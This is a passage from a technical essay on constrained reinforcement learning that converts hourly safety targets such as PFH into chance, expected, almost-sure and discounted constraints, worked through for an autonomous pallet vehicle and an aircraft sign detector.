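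Ono and colleagues measured how much caution the union bound added on a map with randomly placed obstacles. For risk limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, their policies had an expected 0.087, 0.0095 and 0.0009 unsafe steps per run. In 10,000 simulated runs, the failure rates were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%. The last rate is based on about six failures, but the first two suggest that failing runs averaged little more than one unsafe step, so the bound was nearly exact.

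It would be much looser for the pallet vehicle. A five-second incursion takes up 50 steps at ten decisions a second, and 500 if the manufacturer installs a controller ten times faster. The expected count would grow tenfold although nothing had changed for the people in the aisle.

Discounting weakens the argument in the other direction. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide an allowed probability $\delta$ equally among the steps of a run and ask what a discounted limit then guarantees. For a run of $T+1$ steps, they prove that the probability of any unsafe state is at most $\kappa\delta$, with

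$$\kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

For the vehicle's 3,600 steps, $\kappa$ is about 1.2 if $\gamma = 0.9999$, which a designer can easily correct for. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about $1.4\times10^{14}$ and there is no guarantee, because a policy could enter an occupied area at the end of every delivery and add almost nothing to the discounted sum.

Mestres and colleagues still discounted the costs when they trained humanoid robots and drones, because it worked better in practice. They also tried training on the probability directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because the only feedback was whether the whole run was safe, which is a very sparse signal. Designers thus have practical reasons to prefer the settings in which the link to a probability is weakest.

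### Time in the unsafe area and entries into it

One of the survey's forms limits the expected number of steps in unsafe states, and Wachi and colleagues treat it as a special case of the expected cost, with a cost of 1 at every unsafe step. It measures time spent, whereas a hazard rate counts how often the hazard occurs. The following three patterns all have the same expected number of unsafe steps:

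| In 1,000 deliveries | Expected unsafe steps per delivery | Expected entries per delivery | Probability of any entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery has one entry, lasting ten seconds | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One delivery has 100 separate entries of one step each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A hundred deliveries have one entry of one step each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The undiscounted expected number of entries into the occupied area is the closest match to a tolerable hazard rate. For rare hazards that seldom recur within a run, it nearly equals the probability of at least one entry. To count entries, the cost must depend on two successive states, because an entry is a step from outside the area to inside it. Gu and colleagues write this cost as $C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. If the cost depends only on the current state and action, the designer has to add a flag to the state that records whether the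 vehicle was already inside.

Counting entries also has a drawback, because a vehicle that has entered an occupied area adds nothing to the count by staying. A chance constraint is worse in this respect, because the run fails at the first incursion and nothing the vehicle does to people during the rest of the delivery changes that result. A designer who cares about both entries and time spent inside could set a separate limit on each.

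### A limit on every run

The almost-sure forms require the limit to hold with probability one. Applied to the total cost $X$ of a run, the condition is

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(X\le\xi)=1,\qquad\text{where}\quad X=\sum_{h}\gamma_c^{h}\,c(s_h,a_h).$$

The other symbols are unchanged, but $\xi$ is now a budget that no run may exceed, except in a set of runs with total probability zero. The designer sets $\xi$ to 0 to forbid incursions. This form is more useful for a graded cost. For example, the vehicle might be allowed to spend at most ten seconds per delivery within a metre of a person.

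Sauté RL is the representative algorithm. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state, so that the policy can drive more carefully as the budget runs out. The budget starts at $z_0=\xi$ and changes at each step according to

$$z_{h+1}=\frac{z_h-c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma_c}.$$

Without discounting, this is subtraction, so after seven seconds near people, three of the ten seconds remain. The policy receives its ordinary reward while $z$ is at least 0. Once $z$ is negative, a large penalty $n$ replaces this reward at every step. These changes affect only the simulated environment, so an engineer can use almost any reinforcement learning algorithm.

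If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite average penalty would have to stay within budget with probability one, because even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite. But computers need a finite penalty $n$, and a policy may then score better overall by sometimes exceeding the budget. Sootla and colleagues tested different values of $n$ on a simulated double pendulum. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which they attribute to numerical problems. On a simulated robot that steers around hazards, a few runs exceeded the budget. Their results support using Sauté RL to train towards an almost-sure limit, but other methods are needed to prove that a particular controller meets one.

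Adding the remaining budget to the state would not help much with the vehicle's all-or-nothing limit on incursions. The budget would stay at 0 until the first incursion and then become negative, so it would give no warning. The designer would need a graded cost that rises before the hazard, such as one based on closeness to people.

Another almost-sure form applies to each step separately:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_h,a_h)\le\xi\right]=1\quad\text{for every }h.$$

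Here $\xi$ might be a speed limit near people, with the speed as the cost. The survey lists SafeLayer, which Dalal and colleagues published in 2018, among the algorithms for this form. SafeLayer learns a linear model of how each action changes the next cost. Before the vehicle acts, SafeLayer replaces the proposed action with the nearest one whose predicted cost is within the limit. The vehicle can still exceed the limit if the prediction is wrong.

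Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on the total can be rewritten as a limit on each step. A run stays within the total limit exactly when no step uses more than what remains of it, so the remaining amount serves as a threshold that changes over time. This often makes the problem easier, because an algorithm can check one step at a time.

The same device helps with chance constraints. Lu and Yi round the remaining budget to a grid and calculate the probability of overspending by working backwards. If $q(s,b,h)$ is that probability from state $s$ with budget $b$ left at step $h$, then

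$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s',b',h+1),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy chooses and $b'$ is the budget after paying for it. At the end, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. This avoids the union bound, and a long incursion doesn't inflate the result.

Lu and Yi's guarantee requires a lot of data. It compares their policy with the best one that stays below the allowed probability by a margin $\rho$, and the number of samples grows with $1/\rho^2$. Since $\rho$ can't be larger than the allowed probability, a limit of $10^{-8}$ per run makes this factor alone at least $10^{16}$ for every combination of state and action. They also assume a solver for the planning problem and do not claim that one can run quickly.

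### Conditional value-at-risk

Some researchers limit the average cost of the worst runs instead, which lies between the average over all runs and the worst possible run. This average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\nu}\left(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\nu,\,0)\big]\right).$$

$X$ is again the total cost of a run, and $\alpha=0.99$ selects the worst 1% of runs. The best value of $\nu$ is the cost at which that worst 1% begins. If one delivery in 1,000 has 100 unsafe steps and the rest have none, the worst 1% of deliveries average 10 unsafe steps, compared with 0.1 over all deliveries. Chow and colleagues trained policies under such limits in 2017, using a Lagrangian penalty and an extra state. A CVaR limit is useful when some failures are much worse than others, but it adds little when the cost is always 0 or 1. If the probability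 of an incursion is $p$, below 1%, the CVaR is $p/0.01$, so limiting it is equivalent to a rescaled chance constraint. Sootla and colleagues also tried CVaR as a substitute for an almost-sure limit. It failed on a simulated robot arm and did reasonably well on two wheeled-robot tasks, though a significant number of runs still exceeded the budget.

### Risk concentrated in a few starting states

A policy can meet a limit on average incursions per delivery and still be dangerous in one part of the warehouse. Suppose the limit is 0.001 incursions per delivery, and 2% of deliveries start at a dock beside the canteen. A policy that causes an incursion in 5% of those deliveries, and in no others, meets the limit exactly, even though people beside the canteen face fifty times the average risk from each delivery that starts there.

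Training can produce this pattern without any randomness in the environment. Sootla and colleagues designed their double pendulum so that performing the task well conflicted with staying safe. Two algorithms with a limit on average cost learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit, but the costs of individual runs varied widely, and some runs resembled those of a policy trained with no safety limit.

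A chance constraint has the same weakness if the probability includes the random choice of starting state, as in the survey's version. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter constraint, which requires that from every safe state the system reaches, the probability of staying safe for the next $T$ steps is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed risk. The dock beside the canteen would then have to meet the limit by itself.

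Functional safety does not automatically rule out such concentration either. PFH is an average frequency, so a certifier who looks only at the hourly figure for the whole warehouse would also miss the concentration of risk in the canteen. However, hazard analysts normally ask where a hazard occurs and whom it affects before they set the target, while a training algorithm is given only the resulting number.

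### Policies that choose at random

A policy can also use up its allowed risk by choosing between actions at random. Shen and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some optimal policy for their chance constraint randomizes between at most two actions in each state, with a probability that depends on the state. They prove a similar result for expected constraints. If the allowed risk is zero, a deterministic policy is enough.

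Ono and colleagues' Mars landing example shows where choosing between two plans by coin toss could help, although they did not do this. With a risk limit of 1%, the best plan aimed near one scientific target, with a landing risk of 0.990% and an expected rover drive of 637.81 metres after landing. With a limit of 0.1%, the best plan their method found aimed near another target. The expected drive rose to 644.82 metres, while the risk fell to 0.016%, far below the limit. The algorithm found no plan with a risk close to 0.1%, whatever penalty it placed on risk.

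Mixing the two plans fills the gap. *Fast Adaptation of Activity Sensing Policies in Mobile Devices* (2016) gives a formula for such mixtures. If the riskier policy has cost $C_1$, the safer one has cost $C_2$ and the limit is $\xi$, the probability of choosing the safer one is

$$w=\frac{C_1-\xi}{C_1-C_2}.$$

For the two landing plans, $w=(0.990-0.1)/(0.990-0.016)\approx0.91$. The spacecraft would take the riskier plan, which has nearly ten times the allowed risk, about 9% of the time, and the mixture would still meet the limit exactly. In return, the expected drive would be about 60 centimetres shorter.

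Few mission managers would accept this trade, but it breaks none of their written rules. Before the coin is tossed, the probability of failure really is 0.1%. A pallet vehicle that drove fast through the packing area on one delivery in eleven could meet its hazard rate in the same way, and over a year it would have the promised number of incursions. But the fast behaviour would fail the limit if an assessor examined it separately, and it would receive only one eleventh of the testing. Designers can avoid this problem by requiring a deterministic policy, which gives up some reward. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an algorithm that efficiently computes nearly optimal deterministic policies under expected and almost-sure constraints. However, a deterministic policy can still concentrate its risk in a few starting states,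 so forbidding random choice does not protect the people beside the canteen.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Almost-sure constraints are sometimes impossible to satisfy, even though they seem the natural choice where people could be killed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Model Predictive Control with Probabilistic Control Barrier Function*, Shen, Wachi and colleagues (2024) note that no controller can satisfy safety constraints with probability one when random disturbances are unbounded, so they relax them to chance constraints. Suppose a vehicle always aims to stop 50 centimetres short of a person, and its stopping position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The probability of overshooting is about $8\times10^{-24}$ per stop. That is negligible next to any safety integrity target, but it isn't zero, so the policy fails the almost-sure constraint.

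The vehicle can comply only by staying in the dock, and a drone in gusty air may have no way to comply at all. Engineers can make the requirement feasible again by assuming a maximum disturbance, which is often realistic, since a braking truck can slide only so far. The guarantee then holds only while disturbances stay within that maximum, and if the maximum is set very high, the vehicle will hardly move.

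Chance constraints have a similar problem over unlimited time. If the probability of an incursion in each hour is at least $p > 0$, whatever happened before, the probability of $n$ hours without one is at most $(1-p)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. If that probability is exactly $10^{-7}$, a vehicle has about a 37% chance of completing $10^7$ hours without an incursion. A chance constraint therefore needs a stated duration, and the same $\xi$ is a much stricter limit for a year than for a six-minute delivery.

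Algorithms differ in what they do when no policy can meet the limit. Chance-constrained dynamic programming first calculates the smallest expected number of unsafe steps any policy can achieve, and reports "infeasible" if this exceeds the limit. Because that number can be larger than the probability of failure, the algorithm may occasionally reject a limit that some policy could meet. With a Lagrangian penalty, the multiplier keeps rising, which an attentive engineer will notice. The equivalence that Sootla and colleagues prove for Sauté RL assumes that a policy with finite cost exists under an infinite penalty. With the finite penalty used in practice, training returns a policy whether or not that assumption holds.

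## Converting an hourly hazard rate into a constraint

The vehicle's limit is $10^{-7}$ incursions per hour, but a training algorithm works with episodes and decisions, so the designer has to restate the limit per episode or per decision. The arithmetic is short, but each step relies on an assumption, and one common choice can miss the target by a factor of a hundred million.

### From a rate to a probability

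If incursions happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, their number in $t$ hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The probability of at least one is then

$$P(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}\approx\lambda t,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $\lambda t$ is far below 1. For $\lambda=10^{-7}$ per hour:

| Period | Expected incursions, $\lambda t$ | Probability of at least one |
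|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds, one vehicle | $2.8\times10^{-10}$ | $2.8\times10^{-10}$ |
| Six-minute delivery, one vehicle | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| One year, one vehicle | $8.8\times10^{-4}$ | $8.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| One year, fleet of 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Ten years, fleet of 1,000 | 8.8 | 0.9998 |

Over short periods the two columns agree. For a fleet they diverge, because the expected number keeps growing while a probability can't exceed 1. PFH belongs in the middle column. According to IEC's *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour*, a dictionary entry based on the 2021 machinery standard IEC 62061, the older name "average probability of dangerous failure per hour" is no longer in use, though the acronym is still used.

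In their lecture slides *Calculation of PFH*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the expected number of dangerous failures in an interval by the interval's length. For a component that can fail only once between tests, this gives $(1-e^{-\lambda\tau})/\tau$, which is close to $\lambda$ if the interval $\tau$ is short. They warn that an average failure rate calculated this way falls towards zero over long intervals. For example, dividing 0.9998 by the fleet's $8.76\times10^7$ hours gives $1.1\times10^{-8}$ per hour, which is too low by a factor of almost nine.

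### From an episode to a decision

Suppose the designer trains the vehicle on ten-second episodes, about the time it needs to pass someone in an aisle. At ten decisions a second, each episode contains 100 decisions, so the limits are

$$10^{-7}\times\frac{10}{3600}\approx2.8\times10^{-10}\ \text{per episode}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2.8\times10^{-10}}{100}\approx2.8\times10^{-12}\ \text{per decision}.$$

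With six-minute deliveries, the limit per episode rises to $10^{-8}$ and the limit per decision stays the same. The hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the hourly limit, so the network may cause at most $9.7\times10^{-11}$ incursions per ten-second episode.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same conversion for flight control. They started from a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, with ten inputs a second, and solved for the probability $p$ of failure per input:

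$$p=\frac{-\ln(1-10^{-9})}{10\times3600\times10}\approx2.78\times10^{-15}.$$

The aircraft's limit per decision has the same leading digits as the vehicle's because both systems make ten decisions a second. The aircraft target is a thousand times stricter than the vehicle's, since $10^{-9}$ in ten hours is $10^{-10}$ per hour. For a slow system with one input a minute and a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the limit is $1.67\times10^{-11}$ per input. A limit per decision depends partly on how often the computer runs. If the manufacturer installs a controller that makes 100 decisions a second, the vehicle's limit falls to $2.8\times10^{-13}$ per decision, although people in the aisle face the same risk as before.

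Butler and Finelli assume that each input independently has the same probability of failure. The vehicle's limit does not depend on that assumption if it applies to the average probability that a decision step begins an incursion. Expected counts add whether or not the events are independent, so an average of $2.8\times10^{-12}$ over 36,000 steps gives $10^{-7}$ expected incursions per hour.

Most steering errors do no harm, though, so making one is different from beginning an incursion. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) calculates the acceptable error probability for sensors from the upper limit on PFH and the rate at which the system requests an operation. The required performance for SIL 3 is $1-2.5\times10^{-8}$, which is consistent with four requests an hour because $10^{-7}/4=2.5\times10^{-8}$. Spread over the vehicle's 36,000 decisions an hour,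 the same SIL 3 limit is 9,000 times stricter per decision.

For steering, the more natural unit is an encounter with a person. If the vehicle meets 20 people an hour, it may cause at most $5\times10^{-9}$ incursions per encounter. A designer who trains only on ten-second encounters should use this limit rather than $2.8\times10^{-10}$, which is an average over all ten-second stretches, including the many in empty aisles. The FAA's guidance similarly uses the "at risk" time for failures that matter only in certain phases of flight.

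The mix of simulated encounters also matters. Suppose a person is kneeling in one simulated encounter in ten but only one real encounter in 10,000. An unweighted average over training episodes then gives encounters with kneeling people 1,000 times too much weight. The designer can correct this by weighting incursions in those episodes by 0.001 and incursions in all others by about 1.11. But this requires knowing the warehouse's operational profile, including how often people kneel there.

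### Matching targets to constraints

Safety targets come in several units, and each fits a different form of constraint:

| Safety target | Closest constraint |
|---|---|
| Rate per hour (THR, PFH) | Undiscounted long-run average cost, with a cost of 1 for each entry into the hazard |
| Probability per mission, such as a flight or an approach | Chance constraint over the whole mission |
| Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Chance constraint over an episode that begins with the demand |
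| None of the SIL bands | Almost-sure constraint |

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) gives the long-run average constraint as

$$\rho_c(\pi)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b.$$

If the cost $c$ is 1 when the vehicle enters an occupied area and 0 otherwise, $b$ is $10^{-7}/36{,}000$, or $2.8\times10^{-12}$ per step. If the designer instead sets $c$ to 1 for every step spent inside, a five-second incursion adds 50 to the total cost, and the same $b$ permits only $2\times10^{-9}$ such incursions per hour. The average must include only steps when the vehicle is operating, because counting steps while it is parked overnight can halve the average cost without making the driving any safer.

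This form matches the way reliability engineers calculate PFH. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a method that represents equipment as a Markov chain and counts the "jumps" from safe into dangerous states once the chain has settled down. A fixed policy also turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the long-run fraction of steps that the vehicle spends in state $s$, and $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ under the policy, then

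$$\text{incursions per hour}=36{,}000\sum_{s\notin S_{\text{unsafe}}}d_\pi(s)\sum_{s'\in S_{\text{unsafe}}}P_\pi(s'\mid s).$$

Aviation also uses a long-run average, but calls it a probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. Engineers normally calculate it by dividing the probability of the failure condition during one typical flight by the flight's duration. The FAA notes that the result can differ significantly from the predicted average rate.

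The vehicle's designer faces the same problem when converting a limit per delivery into an hourly rate. A limit of $10^{-8}$ per delivery corresponds to $10^{-7}$ per hour only if deliveries take six minutes. If most of the risk arises at the dock and the warehouse shortens its deliveries to three minutes, the same policy causes up to $2\times10^{-7}$ incursions per hour.

Average-cost algorithms are less common than episodic or discounted ones, partly because they are harder to analyse. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) proves a guarantee for a controller that learns without being reset. With high probability, its total constraint violation over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$, so the bound on its average violation shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. Even with a constant of 1, the bound would guarantee an average of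 $2.8\times10^{-12}$ only after about $10^{23}$ steps. This is a worst-case bound for problems with finitely many states. A real controller could do much better, but the bound cannot be used to prove that it does.

Mission targets are easier to express as constraints because a mission has a beginning and an end. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives an example in which a learned aircraft component may fail to detect the runway in at most $10^{-4}$ of approaches. A chance constraint with $\xi=10^{-4}$ over one approach expresses this target directly.

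PFD is slightly harder to apply because IEC 61508 defines it as unavailability, the probability that a function cannot respond when called on. A learned emergency brake might always respond but sometimes wrongly classify the aisle as clear. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a textbook-style chapter, argues from this definition that software's failure probability per demand is not strictly comparable with PFD. Under some of its assumptions, software that often gives the wrong answer would have an average PFD of zero. The standard's notes give some support for a broader reading, since they include failures caused by the demand itself, with a probability per demand. A designer would be wise to count wrong answers as failures whichever reading is correct.

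An almost-sure constraint has no counterpart in the SIL tables because it requires a failure probability of zero, while the lowest band ends at $10^{-9}$ per hour or $10^{-5}$ per demand. The chapter interprets those limits as the strictest claims that IEC 61508 allows. An almost-sure guarantee depends on assumptions, such as a minimum grip on the warehouse floor, so the hourly target applies to the assumptions instead. If the vehicle is certain to stop in time on a dry floor, the manufacturer still has to show how rarely an oil spill will lead to an incursion.

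### How discounting distorts the target

In the earlier example, a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ gave an incursion one minute ahead a weight of 0.0024. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains that a discounted total is equivalent to an undiscounted total over a run of random length. Here the run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. The algorithm therefore counts costs as if deliveries lasted about ten seconds, rather than the six minutes the designer may have in mind.

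| Discount factor | Average length of equivalent run | Weight after 60 seconds | Weight after six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 0.0024 | $1.9\times10^{-16}$ |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | 0.55 | 0.027 |
| 0.9999 | 17 minutes | 0.94 | 0.70 |

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) offers a formula for converting a frequency into a discounted limit. If dangerous actions make up a fraction $d_{\text{rate}}$ of all actions and are spread evenly over time, the limit on the discounted total is

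$$d\approx\frac{d_{\text{rate}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The worked example allows one dangerous action in ten, so the limit is $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$. For the vehicle, the formula gives a limit of $2.8\times10^{-12}/0.01=2.8\times10^{-10}$, the same as for a ten-second episode.

The assumption of even spacing fails for a policy that drives perfectly for four minutes of every delivery and then always enters an occupied area. Discounting gives that incursion a weight of $0.99^{2400}\approx3.3\times10^{-11}$, so the policy easily meets the discounted limit. Yet it causes ten incursions an hour, a hundred million times the target. Yu and colleagues make the general point that a policy can satisfy a limit on discounted cost and still exceed the matching limit on its long-run average.

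A designer could apply the discounted limit from every state the vehicle reaches, rather than only from the start. The four-minute policy would then fail, because its discounted cost just before the incursion is close to 1. In a settled system, this rule enforces the hourly rate, since the discounted costs from all visited states average $\rho_c/(1-\gamma)$. But it is too strict. A moving truck usually becomes unable to avoid an incursion at least one step before it happens, and any policy that ever reaches such a state breaks the limit. The rule is therefore close to an almost-sure constraint, with the same risk that no policy can satisfy it.

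Raising $\gamma$ is the more practical remedy. With $\gamma=0.9999$, a designer can easily correct for the distortion over a six-minute delivery. But to give an incursion one hour ahead a weight of 0.99, the designer would need $1-\gamma\approx2.8\times10^{-7}$, which would make learning very slow and unstable with ordinary methods.

Averaging over steps can cause a similar error even without discounting. The algorithm in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* constrains the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over all steps. Suppose the designer wants the probability of any incursion during a delivery to be at most $10^{-8}$ and uses $10^{-8}$ as the limit on the average unsafe fraction. One-step incursions could then occur in $3.6\times10^{-5}$ of deliveries, which is 3,600 times the target. The paper's remedy is to tighten the limit according to how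 long the system must remain safe. Here, dividing by the 3,600 steps in a delivery again gives $2.8\times10^{-12}$.

### A derivation for an aircraft sign detector

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the whole conversion, from a safety target to the error rate of a neural network, using an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground as its example. The network checks camera images for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft approaches a restricted area. Pai leaves automatic braking out of the analysis.

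Pilots look for the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a target of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. A fault tree assigns $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs. An average flight encounters two signs, so this is halved to $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. Including the network in the fault tree departs from normal practice, which reserves such calculations for hardware. Pai justifies it by arguing, as described earlier, that a deterministic program fails with a definite frequency when its inputs arrive at random.

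The system has twelve images to find each sign, a number that depends on the aircraft's speed and braking. At 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. If the network must detect the sign from 85 metres away, about 1.2 seconds remain. Twelve images in that time is roughly ten a second, the same rate at which the aircraft makes decisions.

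The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If each image has the same probability $p$ of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

$$P(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This reaches $2\times10^{-4}$ at $p\approx0.124$. Pai rounds this down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, for which the formula gives $5.0\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the target. The voting rule therefore lets the system meet a demanding target even if the network misses one sign image in ten.

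The result is sensitive to the details of the rule. Dmitriev and colleagues, who designed the original version of this system, required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. The same formula then gives a probability of $4.0\times10^{-4}$, twice Pai's target. Pai adds a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per sequence, which is one standard deviation above the average. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed that ratio in about 11% of sequences, so it makes more sense as a warning level than as a strict limit.

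### Sample size and confidence

Next, Pai asks how many images a tester needs to check the miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average over $\eta$ independent samples differs from the true value by more than $\epsilon$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the tester needs

$$\eta\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Pai sets $\epsilon$ to half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012, and $\delta$ to $10^{-3}$. This gives

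$$\eta\ge\frac{\ln 2000}{2\times0.012^2}\approx26{,}393.$$

The samples must be independent, and successive images of the same sign are nearly identical, so the requirement is closer to 26,393 separate approaches to a sign than to 44 minutes of video at ten images a second. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and is therefore pessimistic. As an alternative, Pai suggests the normal approximation, which would need about 6,800 samples at a miss rate near 0.1.

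Pai makes $\delta$ "proportional to the order of magnitude" of the safety target, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The target limits how often the system misses signs, while $\delta$ limits how often the test gives a misleading result. Pai's choice of $\delta$ corresponds to a confidence level of 99.9%. At 95% confidence, the tester would need only 12,809 samples, and the target of $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation would be unchanged. There may still be good reasons to want more confidence for a more dangerous function.

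The same distinction applies to training guarantees. Suppose an algorithm produces a policy that meets the limit of $10^{-7}$ incursions per hour in 95% of training runs. If the policies from the other 5% have a rate of $10^{-4}$, the average over all runs is about $5\times10^{-6}$ per hour, fifty times the limit. The designer has to state the 5% separately rather than put it into the constraint or subtract it from the target, and someone has to find out how bad those policies are.

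### When misses occur together

The easy requirement of 0.1 per image is sufficient only if the misses are independent. Glare from a low sun, or snow covering half the sign, affects all twelve images of an approach. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in every image or misses it in every image. The voting rule is then useless, and the probability of missing the sign is 0.1, or 500 times the target.

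A small amount of correlation is enough to break the target. Suppose glare makes the network miss all twelve images in one approach in 1,000, while its misses in other approaches are independent:

| Pattern of misses | Average miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.25 |
| All images in one approach in 1,000, otherwise independent | 0.1 | $1.0\times10^{-3}$ | 5 |
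| Always all twelve or none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A test of the average miss rate per image can't distinguish these three networks.

Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated series, so the assumption of independence is false, but argues that the assumption is used only to define the requirements, not to verify them. Testers must use realistic, correlated image sequences and check all the requirements, including the original one of $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a network that meets all the requirements also meets the target.

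This defence works for the full list of requirements, because the list includes the target itself, but not for the limit of 0.1 per image alone, which even the worst network in the table satisfies. The derived figure gives developers a useful early goal, since a network that misses far more than one image in ten is unlikely to succeed. But it does not replace the test of whole approaches, which required the most resources. The derivation also covers only missed signs. Pai says that leaving out false detections and misclassifications makes the present requirements too optimistic.

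### When the component acts

The sign detector does not steer the aircraft, so its output has almost no effect on the next image, which depends on the pilot and the taxiway. The runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* doesn't operate the aircraft's controls directly either, and Butler and Finelli's model assumes that an external system supplies the inputs. In all three cases, engineers can describe the inputs first and then ask how often the software fails on them.

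The vehicle's steering controller helps to create its own inputs. If it drifts towards a rack, the next sensor reading comes from an unusual position, where the controller may have had little training and is more likely to make another mistake. The frequency of each situation now depends on the policy, so the earlier formula for the probability of failure becomes

$$p_\pi=\sum_x d_\pi(x)\,f_\pi(x),$$

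where $d_\pi(x)$ is how often policy $\pi$ brings about situation $x$, and $f_\pi(x)$ is the probability that it fails there.

Suppose that five wrong decisions in a row cause an incursion. If the errors are independent, each with probability $p$, the limit of $2.8\times10^{-12}$ requires $p^5\le2.8\times10^{-12}$, so the controller can make an error in almost 0.5% of its decisions. If each error instead raises the probability of another to a half, the probability of five in a row is $p\times0.5^4=p/16$. Then $p$ can be at most $4.4\times10^{-11}$, which is about a hundred million times lower than with independent errors.

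Feedback can also help, since a good controller corrects its drift. Either way, a designer can infer little about incursions from a limit on errors per decision without knowing how the errors affect later decisions. Constrained reinforcement learning has an advantage over Pai's method here because it constrains averages over runs that the policy itself generates. A limit on entries into the occupied area therefore accounts for both drift and recovery, as the simulator represents them.

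Recorded data are less helpful for the same reason. A million images from aircraft taxiing under human control can test a sign detector reasonably well, but even a million hours of recordings from human-driven pallet trucks would contain few of the positions that a learned controller reaches, and retraining the controller would change those positions. People in the warehouse also respond to how the vehicle drives. If it always gives way, they may start stepping in front of it, which raises the number of encounters per hour and so lowers the number of incursions the designer can allow per encounter.

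## Whether constrained training meets its limit

A correctly converted limit is useful only if training finds a policy that stays within it. The algorithm must estimate harm from a limited number of simulated runs, and it changes the policy after every batch. Recent experiments that limited the probability of harm allowed it in between 2% and 15% of runs, and some methods exceeded even those limits.

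### A policy update that respects the constraint

Mestres and colleagues, who proved the earlier result on discounted limits, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly among obstacles. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network to minimize $V_0(\theta)$, the negative of the expected reward, while keeping $V_1(\theta)\le 0$. For a chance constraint, $V_1$ is the probability of an unsafe run minus the allowed probability.

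The gradient $\nabla V_0$ points in the direction in which $V_0$ rises fastest, so ordinary training steps the opposite way. RSGF-RL looks for the step $\xi$ closest to that direction that also satisfies a safety condition:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac12\|\xi+\nabla V_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V_1+\nabla V_1^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0.$$

The middle term of the condition is a linear estimate of how the step will change $V_1$, and the last term allows for the estimate's error, which grows with the length of the step. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much of the remaining safety margin one step may use. If the policy is already unsafe, the step has to make it safer. In practice, the algorithm takes an ordinary PPO step, keeps it if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest step that does.

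Constrained policy optimization (CPO), published in 2017, is an earlier, related method. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CPO tries to maximize the predicted gain in reward at each update while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the change in the policy small. If no update can meet both conditions, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost.

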